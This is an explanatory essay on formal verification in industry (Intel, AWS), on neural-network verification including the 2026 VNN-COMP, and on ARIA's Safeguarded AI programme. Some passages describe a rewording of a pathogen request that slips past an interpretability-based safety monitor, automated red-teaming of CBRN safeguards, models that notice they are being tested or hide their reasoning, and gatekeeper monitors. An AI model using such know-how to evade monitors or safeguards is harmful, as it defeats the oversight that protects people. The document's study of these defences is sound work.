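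Intel had found the bug in mid-1994 and quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed it independently and told computer magazines. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy, which infuriated the rest. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. The company took a $475 million charge, according to its 1994 annual report.

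In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, the trade journalist Linley Gwennap had expected the replacements to cost less than $10 million. Gwennap also thought customers would struggle to win damages, since they would have to show that a wrong result had caused a significant loss. So most of Intel's loss came from angry customers, not from harm the bug had done.

### Why a chip is hard to patch

The faulty table was a pattern of transistors in the silicon, so Intel had to change a manufacturing mask, produce new chips and get them into computers that people already owned. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped 4–5 million flawed chips, and that each replacement would cost $150 to make and $100 to ship and install. At those figures, replacing them all would have cost over $1 billion.

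Programs could avoid the bug by checking each divisor before dividing. If the divisor could trigger the bug, the program multiplied both the divisor and the dividend by 7/8, which left the answer unchanged. This slowed programs by less than 5%, but it protected only people who obtained new versions of their software.

Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, Intel's processors could load small corrections to their microcode, the built-in instructions that carry out complicated operations. Intel admitted that these corrections would not have fixed the division bug (Gwennap, 1997), and they cannot fix the large majority of chip bugs.

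### Proof instead of tests at Intel

Formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel since the Pentium bug, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). For years, though, Intel's engineers mostly used proofs in addition to a full programme of tests. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains why this looks like a poor investment. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets the credit. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a lot finds only a few more bugs at considerable cost.

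For the Core i7, Intel therefore dropped most of the tests for the execution cluster, the part of the processor that computes the result of every microinstruction. Microinstructions are the basic operations into which the processor breaks down a program, and the design had more than 2,700 of them.

Testing a chip design in simulation is slow. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. Intel's simulation of the whole chip ran at two to three cycles a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. Before manufacture, a large server farm could simulate at most a few minutes of real use.

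The engineers used symbolic simulation instead, in which the inputs are symbols rather than particular zeros and ones. For a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*, ordinary simulation needs four runs to cover every case. Symbolic simulation needs only one, which gives the formulas "exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1" for the sum and "both are 1" for the carry. Software then compares these formulas with the specification. For large circuits, the formulas can become too big to handle, so the engineers had to split multiplication and division into smaller steps. They also wrote an invariant with about 800 parts for the logic that controls the cluster.

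Five to eight people worked on the project at any time, for about 20 person-years in total. That is comparable to a testing team for such a cluster, perhaps slightly more. A new processor design takes over 500 engineers two to three years, so the verification was at most about 2% of the work. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, it would have cost $8 million. Even if it had replaced no tests, it would have been worth the money if it cut the risk of another $475 million loss by 1.7 percentage points.

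Five bugs got past the proofs. Tests of the whole chip caught two, and three reached the first manufactured chips, but Intel fixed those before full production. In two of the five cases, the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs in time, and in the other three, the specification was wrong. In one of those three, engineers had reused both the design and its specification from an earlier project and overlooked the same intended change in both.

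Even so, no other cluster had so few bugs in the manufactured chips. The execution cluster may have suited the method because most of its units are self-contained. But Intel has kept paying for the method. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive verification of execution engines had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. The paper also describes using symbolic simulation to look for data leaks, after the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities showed that a processor could compute correct results and still reveal secrets.

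### Checking designs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs databases and storage on huge numbers of machines, any of which can fail at any time. Since 2011 its engineers have used TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker explores every possible order of the steps, usually for a small version of the system, and reports any order that breaks a stated rule.

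In an invented example, two programs keep a list of server addresses up to date. The first checks that its list is newer than the one in use, then pauses. The second installs an even newer list. The first then resumes and overwrites that list with its own, which is now outdated. Testers could easily miss this bug because it depends on the first program pausing between the check and the installation. A model checker tries every order of the programs' steps, including this one.

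Chris Newcombe, who introduced TLA+ at Amazon, had trouble interesting colleagues at first because engineers had almost no spare time for it (*Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*). Then AWS launched a new database, DynamoDB, in January 2012. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how the TLA+ model checker found that DynamoDB could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. Reviews and extensive testing had missed the bug, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps.

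Engineers learned enough TLA+ to get useful results in two to three weeks, while the makers of ACL2 estimate that their proof tool takes several months to learn. This is probably mostly because the TLA+ model checker does the searching, so engineers don't have to write a proof. By 2023, engineers at Amazon Web Services had put more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repositories (Amazon Web Services, 2023).

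TLA+ checks designs rather than finished programs, and only designs that somebody has modelled. In October 2025, a bug much like the one with the two address lists affected DynamoDB and contributed to a large AWS outage. On the TLA+ mailing list, Felipe (2025) suggested that checking and updating the records in separate steps had worked for so long that nobody expected a problem. Intel, which has also used TLA+, had a similar but smaller problem when one design bug reached silicon in the areas its engineers had checked before writing the circuit description. *Industrial Use of TLA+* attributes the bug to an unfounded claim that two parts of the processor would never interact.

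### Answers without visible proofs

AWS customers write policies that state who may do what with their data. For example, a policy might let the user Eve read and write image files in Eve's folder. A company with hundreds of policies may want to know whether anyone else can read those files. The company cannot find out by testing, because there are too many combinations of users, files and conditions to test.

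An analysis tool can translate the question into logic: do the policies allow any request from someone other than Eve to read a file in her folder? An automatic solver either finds such a request, which shows the customer the gap, or establishes that none exists. The customer gets the answer without seeing a proof. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) quotes Rod Chapman of AWS as saying that this frees users from having to "test" a nearly infinite number of cases.

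The experts' work is to build the translation. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) extended the translation to several types of interacting policy. Once such a tool exists, answering more questions mainly takes more computers, so this branch of formal methods already scales with compute, although the customer still has to ask the right question.

### Replacing the authorization engine

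AWS's authorization engine applies these policies. More than 200 services rely on it, and they call it a billion times a second. By 2019, its developers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter decisions for existing customers. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years building a replacement and proving it correct, which they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

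They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language in which developers state what each function must do and an automatic solver tries to prove that it does. They also proved 52 general statements about the specification, for example that a rule denying access always overrides one allowing it. The program is 2,751 lines long, and the specification, proofs and descriptions of Java's libraries total about 13,000 lines.

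Customers depended on the old engine's exact behaviour, so the specification had to match it, and checking this was the hardest part. Early tests on random inputs revealed 13 differences. The team then ran both engines on real requests, using only the old one's decisions, and found seven more. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine used them. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, equivalent to all requests over about 12 days.

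AWS switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident, and the time per decision fell by 65% on average. Some of the gain came from rewriting an old program, but the proofs helped too, because the team could optimise the code and prove that its answers stayed the same. CompCert, by contrast, produces slower code than GCC.

Proof and programming took only about a third of the effort, and testing took another third. The rest went into a new compiler that turned Dafny into readable Java, so that AWS engineers who did not know Dafny could review the result. The compiler has not been proven correct, and the team relied on those reviews and on testing, including fuzzing, to check it.

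### Proofs that broke after unrelated edits

The proofs were also hard to maintain. As the project grew, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it. Repairing the proofs delayed deployment by up to 14 days, which is a long time for a security fix.

Solvers are unstable in this way because they search for a proof by rules of thumb. A trivial edit can change the path of the search, and a proof that took seconds may then never finish. When this happens, the developer has little indication of what to change. According to Donaldson, AWS has identified this instability as one reason Dafny did not spread further within the company.

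Chakarov and colleagues used both computing power and manual work to address the problem. They ran the checks in parallel, which cut the wait from 30 minutes to under 10. They also repeated each proof with different random settings to see how much the solver's computation varied, and blocked changes that made proofs much less stable. But they had to rewrite the most fragile proofs by hand, spelling out more of the reasoning and hiding irrelevant definitions from the solver. In the part of the engine that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of fragile proof obligations fell from 41 to 4.

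So the work still needed expertise, although automation had hidden that need. AWS could cope because it had unusually good access to experts. Rustan Leino, who created Dafny, works at Amazon and was on the team.

### Why most software companies do not follow

A company gains from a proof if the fall in the probability of a failure, multiplied by the loss that the company itself would bear, exceeds the extra cost of the proof. Intel and AWS do well on every part of this comparison, while most software companies do not:

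| | Intel's execution cluster | AWS's authorization engine | Typical business software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to the company from a serious bug | Replacing millions of chips | Losing the trust of many customers at once | Usually a patch and some complaints |
| Use of one component | In every processor of that design | In more than 200 services | In one product |
| Specification | Must stay compatible with earlier processors | Must preserve existing decisions | Changes often |
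| Expertise | One small team, with methods reused across designs | Specialists; other engineers review ordinary Java | The company would have to hire it |

Suppose a proof costs £1 million and removes a 10% risk of a bug that would cost customers £20 million and the developer £2 million (these numbers are invented). The proof would prevent £2.2 million of expected losses, but only £200,000 of that would be the developer's, so the developer will not buy it. Liability law could reduce this structural shortfall by shifting losses to the developer. But if the bug would cost customers only £2 million, the proof would prevent £400,000 of expected losses in total, and nobody should pay £1 million for it.

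AWS paid for a proof even though it can update its own servers much more easily than Intel can replace chips, so ease of patching does not fully explain which companies pay for proofs. A patch cannot recover data that an outsider has already copied, and AWS also wanted to be able to change the engine safely. For a company whose bugs cause temporary inconvenience, patching is usually cheaper.

ter Beek and colleagues put more weight on discipline and education, and write that too few computer science graduates feel responsible for showing that their software meets its requirements. Better education would help, but it doesn't explain why the same company treats its own programs so differently. For Cedar, a newer policy language, the developers proved properties of a model, wrote the real program separately and compared the two on random inputs. This gives less assurance than the proof of the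 authorization engine, but Cedar had no earlier behaviour to preserve. Amazon has money and experts for both, so the difference suggests that the component matters as well as the supply of experts. More experts would probably bring proofs to more widely shared components, but they would not make a full proof worthwhile for a small product whose requirements change every month.

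## Proving properties of neural networks

Intel could state exactly what division should do, and AWS could use its old authorization engine as the standard for the new one. Neural networks rarely have such an exact specification. But a trained network is a fixed calculation that combines its inputs with learned numbers called parameters, so people can prove things about it. Since 2017, researchers have built tools that do this automatically, and these tools benefit much more from extra computing power than handwritten proofs do.

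### The standard problem

Let *f* be the network, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* the set of permitted outputs. The tool must either prove that

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

or find a counterexample. The most common case is local robustness. Suppose an image classifier gives each class *i* a score *fᵢ*(*x*) and picks the class with the highest score. If the image *x*₀ belongs to class *c*, the specification is:

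for every *x* whose pixel values each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most ε, *f꜀*(*x*) > *fᵢ*(*x*) for every class *i* other than *c*.

With ε = 1/255, each pixel value may move up or down by one brightness step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants, far too many to test.

The simplest method of proof calculates a range for every unit in the network, much as Astrée does for the variables in a program. Take a network with one input *x* and two units:

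*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)  *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)  *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

These units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are called ReLUs. Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and the specification requires *y* ≤ 1.5. Then *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. The specification is true, because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1, but the calculated range for *y* is too wide to prove it. The calculation ignores the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both be large at once.

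Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* fixes this. If *x* is positive or zero, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is again at most 1.

Another fix is to bound *h*₁ and *h*₂ with formulas in *x* instead of fixed ranges. For *x* between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is never more than (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, without any splitting.

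### Exact search

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats the network as a set of linear equations plus one "max" rule for each ReLU. Its solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a unit's input and output temporarily break the "max" rule and repairs them as it goes. It splits a unit into its two cases, zero or positive, only when it has to. This matters because 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases.

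They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. These were about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

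The problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. One set of competition problems shows why by encoding random logical formulas as networks, with one input per true-or-false variable. Each network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A tool that could quickly verify every such network could therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true. Four tools nevertheless solved all 100 of these problems, which have up to 100 variables, so worst-case hardness does not rule out useful results.

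### Methods that use more computing power

The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois. It passes linear bounds like (*x* + 1)/2 through the network layer by layer and adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits units into cases and bounds each case separately. Nearly all of this runs in parallel on graphics chips.

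So formal methods can make use of more compute, but the returns can fall quickly. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six image classifiers trained to be robust. It timed out on 2,994, or 5%. Each additional unit that must be split can double the number of cases, so ten times as much hardware may allow only three more splits.

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it never looks inside them. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Then that answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

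*r* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where each runs from 0 to 1.

The user estimates *p* from the samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies that all give the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, so *r* is about 0.62. With 100,000 copies that all agree, *r* is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing makes the radius about 50% larger.

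That radius is small. In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, a distance of 0.62 allows every value to change by less than half a brightness step. The guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy copies, not the original network, so a user who wants it has to run the network many times for each answer.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, verification researchers have held a yearly competition that resembles the common task method DARPA used for speech recognition. In 2026, thirteen tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

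The share solved varied a lot between sets of problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same classification | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turning advice obeys a given rule | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness, ε = 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
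| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Robustness | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Robustness, with one to all pixels changing | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The sentence filters account for nearly a third of the problems, and without them the share solved drops to 91%. The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on the largest network, though some of those problems let only a single pixel change. It solved only 62% of the problems on transformers, the design behind today's language models, even though the transformers tested were a thousand times smaller.

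A tool's answer of "proved" deserves less trust here than in Lean or Rocq, because the tools do not have to produce a proof that a small checker can verify. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but the people who set those problems had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%. ACT lost points for ten incorrect answers in the main track, so its vision transformer result needs checking.

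Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it over two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. nnenum, an older tool from the same university, came eleventh. This suggests that experts can now build such tools much faster. It does not show that experts are unnecessary, because one of the two researchers, Stanley Bak, has worked on such tools for years.

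The competition is cheap by the standards of AI research. A tool that used the full time allowed on every problem, including those in a smaller second track, would run for 147.5 hours, so thirteen tools would need at most about 1,900 machine-hours. But the organisers call the expense high. They thank two companies for covering computing costs, and have released their platform so that teams can run tests on their own servers.

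### Attempts on language models

VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The small open models that researchers now study have 1 to 2 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

Some researchers have tried to make proofs shorter by first working out how a network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need a better understanding of the network. Their main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, because a proof has to assume the worst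 case for each error and these worst cases add up.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended these proofs to GPT-2, certifying findings about attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, in the first two of the model's twelve layers. In one test, standard bounds certified few cases (8.5% with simple ranges and 0.2% with CROWN's linear bounds), while a method designed for attention certified far more.

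*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines a tool that interpretability researchers use to understand language models. The tool is a simpler network that stands in for part of the model, and each of its units responds to a recognisable topic. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated units for that topic. After a small change of wording, the most active units were those for workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

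For each layer of GPT-2, they proved a limit on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the real output when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds in mind reduced its limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active units that the unit would stay in the top 20.

To cover the whole model, they hope to chain the layers together, much as Leroy chained CompCert's passes. Every output of one layer would have to fall within the range of inputs that the proof for the next layer assumes. In their example layer, that range is still five times too small. They also found that GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym, and no amount of compute could prove the model robust in those cases.

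*BEAVER* (2025) examines a model's possible outputs instead of its layers. It continues until it has covered every sequence whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance, and it provably needs as few runs of the model as any method could. This works best for short outputs. If each token has a probability of one half, a 20-token answer has a probability of about one in a million, and an answer of normal length would fall below any practical tolerance.

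A further proposal, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), would relate transformers to simpler mathematical machines that are easier to analyse.

### No formula for harm

Even a tool that could handle the largest language models would need a specification, and nobody has formally defined a "harmful answer" or a "deceptive plan". The same explanation of how a poison works can help a doctor or a murderer. Whether a plan is deceptive depends on what it is meant to make people believe, which may not be clear from its wording.

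The sentence filters in the competition show what researchers use instead. One filter is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other screens medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, or a point in 30-dimensional space. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, took the smallest box that contained all their points, and required the filter to classify every point in the box the same way.

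α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a new phrasing of the question can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The tool answered every mathematical question it was given, but nobody knows how well the boxes capture what people might actually say.

Developers could train a classifier to recognise harmful text and use it as the specification. A proof would then show that the model never produces text the classifier flags, but the proof would inherit all the classifier's mistakes. More computing power would help check whether the model meets this specification, but would not make the specification a better definition of harm.

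Funding twice as many proof experts would not solve this problem. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes avoiding it by having a powerful neural network write an ordinary program, which people could verify and deploy instead of the network itself. That could work for a messaging app, but nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that does everything a chatbot does.

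### What funders can buy instead

Testing can produce results on the newest models within months. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that would find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Such a system can try more attacks when given more computing power, and a funder can compare its results with those of the human testers. Like fuzzing, this testing cannot show that no successful attack remains.

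Interpretability research has moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems where it could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader cited as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested.

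Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) said that the team now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in real incidents that need explaining. Another is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss warning signs. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

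A funder worried about models already in use has good reason to prefer this work to a proof about two layers of GPT-2. The drawback is that the short proofs Gross and colleagues found depended on a detailed understanding of the network, and two leading teams have now moved away from trying to provide that kind of understanding.

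## Safeguarded AI: the British programme for AI with mathematical guarantees

Engineers can do without a full proof about a neural network if they check every output before it takes effect. This idea is the basis of guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in a May 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. That year the British funder ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to put the idea into practice. By mid-2026 ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm and shifted its applications from physical systems, such as power grids, to computer security.

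### A model, a specification and a verifier

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the framework's three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It can be a prohibition or a limit on risk, such as ARIA's example of an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The verifier checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can check.

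The AI never acts on the world directly. ARIA (2025) planned to build "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents and allow an action only with a valid proof. While the system runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over.

### A worked example: balancing a small power grid

ARIA often names grid balancing as an application. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below Britain's normal 50 hertz (Hz).

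Suppose an AI system controls a battery on a small island and tries to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive (all the numbers here are invented). Every ten seconds it chooses how much power the battery releases or absorbs, up to 30 megawatts (MW). Let *x* be the frequency's distance from 50 Hz, *u* the power the battery releases, and *w* the gap between the rest of the island's supply and its demand. The world model is

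next *x* = *x* + 0.01 × (*u* + *w*)

Nobody knows *w* in advance, but the island's engineers say it always lies between −20 and 20 MW. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. Since *w* can move the frequency by at most 0.2 Hz, the verifier has to show that *x* + 0.01*u* lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

Say the frequency is 49.8 Hz and electricity is cheap, so the AI proposes to charge the battery at 15 MW. Then *x* + 0.01*u* is −0.35, and in the worst case the frequency would fall to 49.45 Hz. No proof of safety exists, so the gatekeeper blocks the action. Charging at 5 MW gives −0.25 and a worst case of 49.55 Hz, so the gatekeeper allows it.

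That proof covers only ten seconds. To cover any length of time, the verifier must also show that the backup can take over from every permitted frequency. Here the backup pushes the frequency towards 50 Hz with up to 30 MW. Starting from 49.5 Hz, it adds 0.3 Hz while the worst imbalance subtracts 0.2 Hz, which leaves the frequency at 49.6 Hz. Every step therefore ends at a frequency from which the backup can take over, and by induction the frequency never leaves its limits.

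The algebra is easy, but building the model takes experts. If a power station fails and *w* drops to −60 MW just after the gatekeeper has allowed charging at 5 MW, the frequency falls to 49.15 Hz, even though the proof was valid. If the engineers widen the range to 60 MW to allow for this, the verifier can no longer prove any action safe, because the imbalance alone could move the frequency by 0.6 Hz. They would then need a battery that reacts faster, or a weaker specification that lets the frequency leave its limits on rare occasions, and somebody with authority over the grid would have to accept that risk. The model also does not account for the battery running empty, in which case the backup fails.

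Few of these questions fall within a proof engineer's expertise. One of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, works on supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes before choosing its applications. For systems like these, the people in short supply may be those who know the system well enough to describe it.

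### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers proved properties of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but no proof covered the landing itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which comes from within the group that wrote the framework paper, argues that the approach might fail but deserves serious investment. It replies to Dickson that the model has to be sound but need not be exact. Every claim in a sound model is true, though the model may leave a lot open. For example, "The imbalance lies between −20 and 20 MW" is vague, but if it is true, any proof that relies on it holds for the real grid.

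The same answer deals with uncertain inputs, and so with Dickson's objection that a prover would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. If the island's frequency meter can be wrong by 0.02 Hz, the verifier only has to subtract 0.02 Hz from the margin. Charging at 5 MW then has a worst case of 49.53 Hz and is still allowed.

The reply makes soundness seem easier to establish than it is. Somebody still has to know that the range is wide enough. The monitor, which the framework's defenders cite as a further layer of protection, would detect the island's failed power station only when the frequency was already at 49.15 Hz. Monitors are more useful when a model goes wrong slowly, for example because new solar panels make the imbalance a little larger each year.

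*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but treating it as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. The essay concedes that there is no proven limit on the error of this approximation. The robot therefore shows that a crude model can be useful, but not that anyone can prove it sound.

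Dickson's best example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The framework paper proposes proving that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects on a person would require simulating years of activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The general reply is that many problems need a model at only one level of detail, which is plausible for an electricity grid, where a few measurable quantities matter most. But nobody has a comparable summary of how DNA sequences cause disease, so a machine relying on a model that reflected this ignorance would have to block nearly every unfamiliar sequence.

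### Would the proofs be strong enough, and affordable?

Dickson also thinks proofs about the physical world will be rough estimates or will cover only short periods. For example, an estimate that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not very reassuring.

The reply distinguishes several kinds of result between certainty and a guess. A verifier might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. It might also calculate a figure that is certain to become correct with enough computing, but not show how close the figure is now. A proven limit on a probability is much stronger than an estimate, but it still depends on the probabilities in the model. Suppose two power stations each fail in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of a million. If storms cause a tenth of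 the failures and always hit both stations, the figure is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Engineers have the least data on these rare combinations.

The reply to the objection about short periods is better. In a black-box simplex design, the verifier has to show only that a conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety after the advanced controller's next step or two, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. The island battery works this way. But the method needs a safe state to return to, such as a grid or a train has. It would not help with a chatbot that has already explained how to make a poison, because the explanation cannot be taken back.

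The framework's defenders concede that engineers have so far verified simpler systems than the ones they have in mind, and that this took a great deal of labour. They expect AI to help build the models and find the proofs. They also point out that developers can reuse a world model and a specification for successive AI systems, which spreads the work across them. Reuse would help a grid operator that keeps the same network and replaces its controller every year, but it would help less where the surroundings change as fast as the AI.

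### How ARIA planned to spend the money

ARIA published its first thesis for the programme in early 2024, and the work is due to end in late 2027. The programme was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. It pictured a secure facility where contained powerful AI would produce narrower AI systems, each with a proof for the setting where people would use it (ARIA, June 2025).

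The plan had three technical areas, and ARIA has since changed all of them:

| Area | Plan in mid-2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | The same for more kinds of system, with the £18m added |
| Machine learning | £18m for a single non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| Applications | Products or pilots in two to four areas, such as energy networks or clinical trials | £20m call for computer security; the first physical projects run to their planned end |

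The work on tools began with theory. ARIA listed 22 theory projects in August 2026, seven of them already closed. Their joint task is to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and certificates. This research relies heavily on experts, many of whom work on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Category theory is suitable because a model of a real system may have to combine a computer program, a physical process and a neural network.

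ARIA chose nine teams for the first round of its applications work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). It planned to narrow the field in July 2026 and fund products that could be in use by the end of 2027.

### The £18 million award that ARIA called off

ARIA wanted to give all the machine-learning money, about 30% of the budget, to one organisation. That organisation would train AI to use the new tools, for example to write world models and find proofs.

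ARIA opened the main competition on 25 June 2025 and set demanding conditions. The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain, with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its AI served humanity. Companies and universities could apply only by creating a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They had up to ten pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for those on governance, security and finance. The deadline was 1 October.

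ARIA then stopped the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same. Many of the skills that the new organisation was supposed to develop would probably appear in general models anyway. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

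Dalrymple said this was because the work had become less valuable, and he did not criticise the applicants. One could instead read it as a shortage of experts, since ARIA expected to find no winner.

### Tools and computer security instead

Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Under the thesis Ammann published in May 2026, the £18 million moved to tools.

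ARIA now wants these tools to serve large numbers of AI agents working at once. Today's proof assistants store proofs as text files written for people. ARIA plans something closer to a database, which would accept a new theorem only after checking its proof and would let many agents try different routes in parallel. Other tools would help people check the specifications and assumptions, because people must still trust these once machines write the proofs. The cancelled non-profit was supposed to maintain the software after 2027. The thesis lists who will do so instead as an open question.

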